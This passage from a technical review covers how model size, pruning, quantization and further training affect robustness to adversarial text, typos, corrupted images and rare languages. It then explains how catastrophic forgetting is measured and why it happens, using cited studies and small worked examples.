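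Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate to under 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of ordinary accuracy. This counts against the third premise for these tasks, because even a model with 7.6 million parameters had enough capacity to resist the attack after training on enough attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer such examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

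Model size helped more when the attack differed somewhat from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues had trained the models against attack text added at the end of the input. When they inserted it 90% of the way through instead, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly with further training or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning.

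### Typing errors

Accidental errors matter more for most products. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) imitated the mistakes people make on the keyboards of 12 languages. They tested three sizes of model from each of three families on tasks that included mathematics, translation and multiple-choice questions. The table shows average scores for instruction-tuned models with one typing error for every ten words. The original scores and points lost are calculated from the published scores and percentages.

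| Family | Parameters (billions) | Score without errors | Share lost | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 / 4 / 12 | 24 / 51 / 61 | 9.9% / 5.7% / 3.7% | 2.4 / 2.9 / 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 / 7 / 13 | 18 / 32 / 38 | 9.5% / 7.9% / 4.3% | 1.7 / 2.5 / 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 / 4 / 8 | 30 / 48 / 50 | 5.7% / 8.2% / 5.7% | 1.7 / 4.0 / 2.9 |

The smallest Gemma and OLMo models lost the largest share of their scores. In points, though, they lost about as much as the largest models in their families, and the smallest Qwen model lost less than the largest. The ordinary accuracy of these small models was so low that neither measure can separate its effect from that of size.

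Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found a more consistent benefit from size on French text with typing errors or missing accents and apostrophes. At the higher of two error rates, Qwen3's loss of accuracy fell from 1.8 points with 8 billion parameters to 0.7 with 32 billion. Gemma 3's fell from 1.3 points with 4 billion to 0.6 with 27 billion. The larger models lost fewer points even though they started out more accurate. However, the largest Gemma model's probabilities worsened more than the smallest's. The average negative log-probability of the correct answer rose by 0.024 for the largest and 0.007 for the smallest, though none of the changes in Gemma's results passed the study's significance test. A product that acts only when the model is confident depends on these probabilities as well as on accuracy.

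The clearest advantage for larger models comes from a less natural test. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems with the wording unchanged but every character encoded as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, from 85.3% to 58.6% with 1.7 billion, from 90.9% to 86.4% with 4 billion, and from 95.6% to 93.0% with 32 billion. Differences in accuracy on ordinary text can hardly account for all of this. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters differed by less than 6 points on ordinary text, but the smaller one lost 27 points and the larger one 4.5. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters started slightly below the 1.7-billion Qwen3 model but lost only 13 points.

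But that is also twice what Qwen3 lost at 8 billion parameters, so something other than size must matter too. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at identifying what a user wants from a short request, and it reports even wider differences. When the requests contained typing errors, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters lost 1.3 points, the earlier Qwen2 of the same size lost 11.7, and a third 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek derived from Qwen, lost 25.9. Of these three, Qwen2 had the highest accuracy on clean requests. The comparison used 500 requests and a single random set of errors, so the exact ranking could change, but parameter count cannot explain such differences between models of the same size.

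### Rephrased prompts and unfamiliar domains

Results conflict on whether larger models are less sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls systematically with size within a series of models. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result in which sensitivity rose slightly with size among Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The standard deviation of their scores across prompts was 0.133 with 7 billion parameters and 0.156 with 70 billion, though the average score also rose. The largest model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

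Among models that answer questions about images, larger versions are sometimes less sensitive to the prompt than smaller ones and sometimes more. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that changing the prompt's format moved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL by 7.1 points in the version with 7 billion parameters and by 2.6 points in the version with 32 billion. For Gemma 3, accuracy moved by 3.9 points in a smaller version and by 5.9 points in the version with 27 billion. *Promptception* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters was very sensitive to wording, while models with 8 billion and 38 billion were about equally stable. This suggests that the benefit of size may level off, although three models are too few to show where.

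The advantage of larger models may also depend on whether a change affects spelling or structure. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compared Qwen3 models that find documents relevant to a query, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models generally lost a smaller share of their ranking quality when queries contained surface errors. This benefit was weaker for paraphrased or reordered queries and varied between datasets.

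These comparisons used already trained models that scored differently on ordinary tests, and most did not control for training data. Awadalla and colleagues did control for it when they tested question answering on unfamiliar subjects, and they found no strong link between size and effective robustness. A developer who moves from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one may therefore get more correct answers about a new subject, but the larger model may not lose any less accuracy when the subject changes.

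## Models made small by compression

Developers can get a small model by training a small network or by training a large one and compressing it. A compressed network keeps some of what the large one learned, so it may be more robust than a network that was small throughout training. Three compression methods are common.

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the ones already closest to zero. For example, pruning half of the weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and 0.01 leaves 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. Developers often train the network further, during or after pruning, so that the remaining weights can compensate.

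Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.4273 rounds to 0.4. A model with 1 billion parameters shrinks from 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Distillation trains a small network on a large one's outputs. If the large network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "wolf", 0.25 for "husky" and 0.05 for "fox", the small one learns to reproduce all three numbers rather than just the label "wolf".

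Pruning reduces the number of working parameters, while quantization keeps the same number but stores each with less precision. A distilled model is a separate network that learns from the large model only through that model's outputs on inputs the developers chose, so it is more like a network that was small from the start of training. Most of the evidence on robustness after compression concerns pruning and quantization.

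### How an average can hide damage

Overall accuracy is an average over groups of inputs, weighted by how common each group is. Suppose 5% of a model's inputs are of a rare kind, and compression lowers its accuracy on these from 80% to 60% but raises it on the rest from 90% to 91%. Overall accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 89.45%, although the error rate on the rare inputs doubles.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such damage in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning, gradually removing the weights closest to zero during training. They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed more or less than overall accuracy.

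| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (32-bit weights) | 76.7% | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, two methods | 76.5% / 76.1% | 119 / 144 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |

The test used a 5% significance level, at which about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a difference by chance, so 16-bit weights did little detectable harm. Pruning 70% of the weights affected more than twice as many classes as reducing them to 8 bits, even though 8-bit weights take up only a quarter of the original memory and pruning leaves 30% of the weights. Some affected classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

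Hooker and colleagues also compared the most common answer of the pruned networks with that of the unpruned ones on each image. At 90% pruning, the two answers differed on about 10% of the test images. These images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. Volunteers examined a sample of images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. In addition, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Part of the apparent damage from pruning is therefore disagreement about images with no clear right answer. *As easy as PIE* (2025) applied the same method to language models and also found that the affected examples were harder for both pruned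 and unpruned models.

Compression can also affect groups of people unevenly. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned 95% of the weights from networks that recognise blonde hair in the CelebA photographs. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of non-blonde people wrongly labelled blonde rose by 6% among women and by half among men, and it doubled among older men. Blonde men appear in only 0.85% of the training images, and blonde women in 14%.

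These increases look large partly because the starting rates were low. The rate of false "blonde" labels rose from 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 1.1% to 2.3% for older men, both still below the women's 4.4%. The opposite error, missing blonde hair, rose more for women. After pruning, the networks missed it in 27% of blonde women, up from 19%, and in 68% of blonde men, up from 63%. The combined error rate rose by about a quarter for both men and women.

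*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces such differences to the gradient and curvature of each group's loss. Let L_g be the average loss on group g, and let pruning change the weights θ by δ. For a small change,

L_g(θ + δ) − L_g(θ) ≈ ∇L_g · δ + ½ δᵀH_gδ

where the matrix H_g, the Hessian, describes how sharply the group's loss curves. Training brings the average gradient over all examples close to zero, but a rare group contributes little to that average, so its own gradient can stay large. Removing the same weights may then raise its loss much more. The paper also describes a way of retraining that largely repairs the disparity.

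### Corrupted images

Hooker and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on images with 12 kinds of corruption and concluded that pruning makes networks much more sensitive to corruption. Their results support this mainly for noise. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on ordinary images, by 4 to 6 points on nine kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and altered brightness, and by 13 to 17 points on three kinds of pixel noise. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%.

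The general conclusion is based on relative losses, which divide each drop in accuracy by the unpruned network's accuracy on the same corruption. A 4-point drop is therefore a larger relative loss where the unpruned network was less accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, the relative loss was 60%, but accuracy fell only from 0.89% to 0.36%.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) define a network's "prune potential" as the largest share of its weights they can remove while the error rate rises by at most half a percentage point. To prune a network, they remove some weights, retrain it in full, and repeat.

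| Network and training data | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 seemed equally easy to prune on ordinary images, but not on altered ones. For ResNet20, prune potential, the share of weights that can be removed without raising error by more than half a point, dropped to almost zero under some kinds of noise. This drop overstates the harm because the half-point limit is strict. Averaged over all corruptions, pruning individual weights from ResNet20 raised error by at most about 2 points more than it did on ordinary images.

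When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of corruption in training and retraining, the networks regained much of their prune potential on other kinds of corruption, though not all of them. These other kinds resembled the ones used in training, since both sets included noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Liebenwein and colleagues advise developers to prune fully only if they can account for all the shifts their product will encounter, and not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur.

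### Compressed networks that became more robust

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that such losses come from unsuitable pruning methods and from starting with too small a network. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10. Two were conventional: pruning once after training and then fine-tuning briefly, and the gradual pruning that Hooker and colleagues used.

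Two other methods rewind the training. Weight rewinding trains the network fully, removes the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, resets the rest to the values they had early in training, and trains again. Learning-rate rewinding removes weights in the same way but keeps the trained values of the rest and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Thirteen rounds of either method remove about 95% of the weights. The table gives results for ResNet-18 at that level of compression.

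| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Prune once, then fine-tune | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Gradual pruning | 93.9% | 73.0% |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1% | 74.3% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.7% | 75.6% |

The last two methods, edge-popup and biprop, start with random weights and learn only which ones to remove, without training the weights themselves. Biprop also reduces each remaining weight to a single bit. With 80% of the weights removed, the best edge-popup networks scored 93.7% on ordinary images and 76.7% on corrupted ones. The unpruned network was more accurate on ordinary images but less accurate on corrupted ones. With 95% of the weights removed, the edge-popup networks lost their advantage on corrupted images.

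Rewinding takes far more training, with 13 rounds totaling about 2,100 passes through the data, compared with 160 for the unpruned network. Diffenderfer and colleagues showed that longer fine-tuning alone could not make a pruned network as robust as repeated rewinding did, but they did not give the unpruned baseline comparable extra training. The rewound networks also used a slightly different version of ResNet-18 from the baseline, though the baseline's version performed better.

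Liebenwein and colleagues also repeated the full learning-rate schedule after each round of pruning and still found damage, so the pruning method can't be the whole explanation. The size of the starting network may account for some of the difference. WRN16-8 has far more parameters than ResNet20 and lost much less of its prune potential, but VGG16 is also large and lost about as much as ResNet20.

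Training data mattered more than compression in these experiments. Training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, raised the unpruned ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. With AugMix, a network pruned by 95% using learning-rate rewinding reached 89.6%, and one pruned once and then fine-tuned reached 85.4%, still well above the unpruned network without AugMix.

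### Language models and rare languages

The largest reported losses from compressing language models are in languages with little training text. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) measured translation quality by COMET, a score that a trained model assigns. When one model was quantized to 4 bits, its score fell from 77.7 to 77.2 for French and from 75.6 to 75.1 for Bengali. At 2 bits, it fell to 73.8 for French and 44.9 for Bengali. Another model, however, lost 8.5 points for Bengali at 4 bits and 0.1 for French.

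Some quantization methods use a sample of text, called calibration data, to find the weights that most need precision. Calibrating with Bengali instead of English text recovered only a small part of the loss, raising the Bengali scores to 48.0 for the first model at 2 bits and 65.8 for the second at 4 bits. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that a widely used family of quantization methods, calibrated with English data, did not harm performance in other languages disproportionately. The first translation model's results at 4 bits are consistent with that finding, but the second model's are not.

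Newer small models also have this problem. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in eight languages. In some languages with little training text or non-Latin scripts, the models no longer produced valid answers, and the two families failed in different languages.

Multiple-choice tests can hide damage from compression. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights from Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a pruning method that needs no retraining. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly in both written and multiple-choice form, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% in English and 39% in Swahili.

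Much of this knowledge could still be recovered. When only the written answer failed, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Recovery was harder in Bengali and Telugu, where ten random attempts produced a correct answer only 12% of the time when the pruned model's usual answer was wrong. Wen and colleagues also found that smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to pick the right option. Pruning an already small model may therefore remove answers that prompting can't recover.

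Calibration data also matters for pruning. *M-Wanda* (2025) found that a few subsets of the calibration languages worked better than the full set. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) removed whole sub-networks from translation models. Quality then declined along much the same curve on unfamiliar subjects as on the calibration data. The same was true for Russian, Mandarin and Spanish, which were absent from the calibration data but have plentiful training text.

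Informal writing seems to cause less trouble. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) added typos, emoji and slang to prompts for Llama 3 8B and five quantized versions. The quantized models performed about as well as the original, and their estimates of their own uncertainty were sometimes more reliable. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantized code-writing models withstand noise in their weights better than the originals do, but this is weak evidence about how they handle unusual inputs.

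### Parameter count as a cause

The pruning results weaken the capacity argument, at least for natural corruptions of simple images. Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights from a ResNet-18, leaving about 560,000 of 11 million, and the pruned network was slightly more robust than the unpruned one. A network with that few weights can therefore represent a function at least as robust as the one the full network learned.

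A network that starts with 560,000 weights might not learn such a function. Hooker and colleagues note that networks trained small had not matched the accuracy of pruned ones on ordinary data, which is why developers start large. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that extra parameters steer training towards solutions that also work on unfamiliar data, and that training on corrupted images can partly replace this effect.

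They also found that, on noisy images, a pruned network gave the same answers as the network it came from more often than a separately trained unpruned network did. A pruned network therefore probably inherits much of its robustness, so testing one doesn't show how robust a network of the same size would be if trained from scratch.

Quantization can also make a model much less reliable without removing any parameters, so developers can't detect the loss by comparing parameter counts alone. The 2-bit translation model had as many parameters as the original, but its Bengali score fell by 31 points and its French score by 4.

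## What forgetting is and how it arises

Further training, like compression, can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well, even though further training removes no parameters. A lower score on an old task may mean that the new training overwrote weights the task needed, or that the model is too small for both tasks. It may also mean that the model still stores what it learned but no longer produces it in response to the usual prompt. Most measures of forgetting are based only on the model's answers, so they do not distinguish these cases.

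### Measures of forgetting

Suppose a model learns T tasks in turn, and let a(i, j) be its accuracy on task i after training on task j. The usual measure is the average drop over all tasks but the last:

average drop = 1/(T − 1) · Σᵢ [a(i, i) − a(i, T)]

The relative drop is each difference divided by the earlier accuracy a(i, i). In the experiment by Paula and colleagues, Gemma lost 24 points on central-bank statements. This is a relative drop of only 43%, even though it left the model no better than random guessing.

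*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that averages over tasks also mix forgetting with backward transfer, an improvement on old tasks that comes from new training. If a model loses 10 points on one old task and gains 10 on another, the average drop is zero.

For language models, researchers can instead measure how much the loss on pretraining text rises, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) does. A rise of 0.1 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than before. This measure detects gradual damage that has not yet changed any answers. But the loss can also rise when a model has only learned a new style. For example, a model trained to give short answers in a fixed format may predict ordinary web text less well without losing any facts.

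*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. A model that scores 80% both times may have answered the same questions correctly, or 15% of its answers may have changed from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues argue that such gains do not offset the losses, because recalling one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

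On multiple-choice tests, some of these flips come from luck. Suppose the model either has the answer or picks at random among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. The corrected measure is

F_true = max( F − [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] · (1 − a_after), 0 )

The subtracted term is the probability that the model answered a question correctly by luck before training and wrongly afterwards, if the two events are independent.

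Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and no answers change from wrong to right. Then F is 10%. The share of lucky answers before training is 0.2/3, or about 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.3 gives 2%, which is subtracted from F to give corrected forgetting of 8%. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not follow from their formula. The example is slightly unrealistic, because a model that guesses again would turn some wrong answers right. The formula predicts that 2% of all answers would change this way, which would make F 12% and corrected forgetting 10%.

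By the same reasoning, a model's accuracy before further training limits how much it can forget. With accuracy a on questions with k options, the share it could answer without luck is (ka − 1)/(k − 1). On four-option questions, that share is 73% for a model that scores 80%, but only 20% for one that scores 40%. A weak model may therefore seem to forget little because it knew few of the answers to begin with, just as it may seem to lose few points under shift.

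Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training. When developers trained base models to write out their reasoning, the models improved a great deal at mathematics and logic, and forgetting was low for most subjects. But forgetting was moderate (10% to 20%) for factual knowledge and higher for questions about culture. A single average over subjects would have hidden these losses.

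A model's answer can go from being marked right to being marked wrong because the model has learned newer information. If a test asks who leads a country and the answer key predates an election, a model that has learned the new leader's name will lose a point. Sanati and colleagues argue that a measure of forgetting should not count such justified changes, though most current measures do.

### What one training step does to an old task

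Let L_A be the loss on an old task A and L_B the loss on a new task B, with gradients g_A and g_B. A step of gradient descent on B moves the weights θ by −ηg_B, where η is the learning rate. The old loss then changes by

L_A(θ − ηg_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η g_A·g_B + ½η² g_BᵀH_A g_B

where H_A is the Hessian of the old loss, its matrix of curvatures.

The sign of the term −η g_A·g_B depends on the directions of the two gradients. A step that helps B also helps A if the gradients point in similar directions, but harms A if they point in opposite directions. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) reports conflicting gradients when successive tasks covered different pairs of digits or different groups of airlines. The gradients mostly did not conflict when the data arrived in chronological order.

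In language models, the gradients of unrelated tasks may be almost perpendicular. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compared ten algorithmic tasks with six algebra tasks in Qwen3-4B and found an average cosine of −0.01 between the gradients of the two groups, on a scale from −1 (complete conflict) to 1 (complete agreement). The measurement covered only the output layer and the last two blocks.

Forgetting can occur even when the gradients are perpendicular, because the curvature term remains. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) shows that if earlier training has brought L_A to a minimum, g_A is zero and the damage comes from this term and higher-order ones. The curvature term grows with the square of the distance moved and with the curvature of the old loss in that direction. A short move in a sharply curved direction can therefore do more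 harm than a long move in a flat one.

The curvature term also helps explain why the learning rate matters. If a developer halves η and takes twice as many steps, the weights move about as far in total and the gradient terms add up to about the same amount, but the curvature terms add up to half as much. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting with the same two parts, the accumulated alignment of the gradients and the squared learning rates. In the experiments of *Forgetting in Language Models*, low learning rates reduced forgetting when models had capacity to spare, but training took many more steps.

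The curvature of the old loss depends partly on pretraining. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that the loss has higher curvature afterwards. Models taken from this late stage forgot more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. In SmolLM, a family of small language models, forgetting rose suddenly at the point in pretraining where the learning rate began to fall.

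*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that language models with 60 million parameters learned new data with less forgetting when they had been pretrained with a higher peak learning rate, even when that rate made their pretraining loss worse. A developer who chooses the starting model with the lowest pretraining loss may therefore choose one that forgets more.

The expansion is accurate only for small changes, and a whole fine-tuning run may make much larger ones. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tracked individual facts through LoRA fine-tuning in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It measured each fact's margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative, and counted the fact as forgotten if the margin fell below zero.

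Su and Zhang used a first-order approximation to predict how small weight changes would move these margins, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But all five predictions of forgetting they made with it failed on new data. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest they had tested the approximation on. They could still calculate reliable upper limits on the probability of forgetting, but only for facts whose sensitivity to weight changes stayed fairly constant during the run.

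### Overwriting and lack of capacity

A model with two weights can show how forgetting happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) give exactly. The new task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0), but these weights give 1.

The gradient of B's loss is (w₁, 0), so training on B lowers w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.9, 1). A's gradient was zero before this step, so its loss rises by 0.005 through curvature alone. The output on A is now 1.9, which is too low. Raising w₁ would reduce A's loss but increase B's. In the second step, this conflict between the gradients, which the first step created, adds 0.009 to A's loss, and curvature adds another 0.004.

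Training ends at the weights (0, 1), where the output on A is 1. A lower learning rate would reach the same weights more slowly. The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, and training on A and B together would find them. This is an example of overwriting, in which the model is capable of both tasks but training on the new one alone does not lead to weights that solve both.

If we add a task C, which maps (0, 1) to 1, no weights satisfy all three tasks. B requires w₁ = 0 and C requires w₂ = 1, but A requires the two weights to add up to 2.

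| Weights | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 0) | Output on C (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), before training on B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), after training on B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2), after training on A and B together | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1/3, 4/3), after training on all three | 5/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

The model lacks the capacity to fit all three tasks, so training on all of them can only spread the error among them. Adding a third weight that multiplies x₁x₂ would be enough, since the weights (0, 1, 1) then give the right output on all three tasks. But the larger model can still forget. If it starts from (0, 2, 0), which solves A and B, training on C alone lowers w₂ to 1 and makes the output on A wrong.

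Developers can tell whether a model forgot a task because later training overwrote it or because the model lacks capacity by training a model of the same size on all the tasks at once. If the new model learns them all, the cause was overwriting. If it fails despite thorough training, a model of that size probably lacks the capacity.

Capacity can also mean the amount of information that the parameters can store, and long pretraining can use it up. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes an experiment in which two small models were pretrained on English and Spanish, one for longer than the other, and then fine-tuned on Spanish. A penalty on the KL divergence kept their predictions close to the original ones on text they had generated themselves. This kind of penalty can almost eliminate forgetting, but the model with the longer pretraining was close to its capacity. It could learn more Spanish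 only by losing some of what it had learned before, and the strength of the penalty set the balance between new learning and forgetting.

### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

One might expect the least similar tasks to interfere most. In the two-weight model, however, the interference depends on the angle φ between the inputs of A and B. Let D be the distance from the starting weights, which solve A, to the weights that solve both tasks. Training on B until it is solved then changes the output on A by

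‖x_A‖ · D · sin φ · cos φ

where ‖x_A‖ is the length of A's input. The factor sin φ reflects how wrong the model is on B before training, and cos φ reflects how much of the correction carries over to A. If the inputs point in the same direction, a model that solves A already solves B, so there is nothing to correct. If they are perpendicular, the correction does not affect A. The product is largest at 45 degrees, which happens to be the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0). There, ‖x_A‖ and D are both √2, so the output changes by 1, as it did in the example.

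Experiments with larger networks have also found that forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), image classifiers learned one task and then trained on a mixture of its data and data from a dissimilar task. Forgetting was worst at intermediate mixtures. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguishes similarity in the features that tasks use from similarity in how the final layer combines those features. As either kind increased while the other stayed fixed, forgetting typically rose to a peak and then fell.

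In the linear model of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), this peak appears only when the model is highly overparameterized, meaning it has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data. The peak may therefore be absent in a small model trained on a lot of data. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows that, in linear regression, the effect of making two tasks more alike can depend on the other tasks in the sequence. Greater similarity reduces forgetting when there are only two tasks, but can increase it when there are four.

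*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in some settings, models that learned from rewards forgot the most when tasks were most similar, about twice as much as when tasks were slightly less similar. In another setting, similarity had no visible effect.

How similar two tasks are also depends on how the network represents them, so a developer cannot judge similarity just by comparing the tasks' subjects. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that encouraging a network to represent the new task differently from the old one reduced forgetting, even though the tasks themselves did not change.

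### Predicting forgetting from changed outputs

Developers who update a language model rarely have a complete list of the abilities they want to preserve, so a warning sign that needs only the new data would be useful. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the updated model's outputs on the new task:

E over x in the new task [ KL(π₀‖π) ]

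Here π₀ is the original model's distribution over answers to x, and π is the updated model's. The first test used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, and the test measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

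The divergence can differ between equally good solutions. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.3 to "2" and 0.1 to "9". One update changes these to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, and another changes them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both updated networks give 99% of the probability to even digits, but the KL divergence is 0.14 for the first and 2.33 for the second.

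Shenfeld and colleagues fitted quadratic curves of forgetting against this divergence and against several alternatives. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explained.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
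| Change in the network's internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of the absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

The total change in weights predicts little about forgetting. This fits the expansion of the old loss, since a large move in a flat direction does not raise that loss. Weighting each change by its importance for the old task should correct for this, but the weighted change accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. The weights may have moved too far for such a local measure to remain accurate, as they did in the experiments by Su and Zhang.

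In a further test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct answers with the lowest possible divergence from the original network. Training on these answers caused less forgetting than any other method they tried. They also use the divergence to explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. For language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use and then tested on unrelated benchmarks, R² was lower, at 0.71. They say they do not know why a larger change on the new task should damage old abilities.

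The link between divergence and forgetting is easier to explain when divergence is measured on old inputs. If the average KL divergence on old questions is K, the probability of a correct answer can fall by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for models that write long answers. Divergence on the new task doesn't limit the loss in this way unless the new inputs are close enough to the old ones. In the two-weight model, if the inputs of A and B are perpendicular, the output on B can change by any amount without affecting the output on A.

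Later tests found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation when models learned from one dataset. On a biomedical dataset, the correlation between divergence and the loss of instruction-following was often negative, though each correlation was calculated from only six trained models.

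The results of Paula and colleagues agree with the original claim, since Gemma had both the largest divergence and the most forgetting. However, their comparison included only three models. A high divergence is a reason to test an updated model more thoroughly, but a low one does not show that its old abilities are intact.

### Erased or out of reach

A model that answers a question wrongly after an update may still have the knowledge needed to answer it. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained further on program code might answer a question about an American president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. A Qwen model trained for mathematics seemed to have forgotten a great deal, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. *CapTrack* (2026) therefore measures a model's underlying competence separately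 from its default behaviour and its compliance with required formats.

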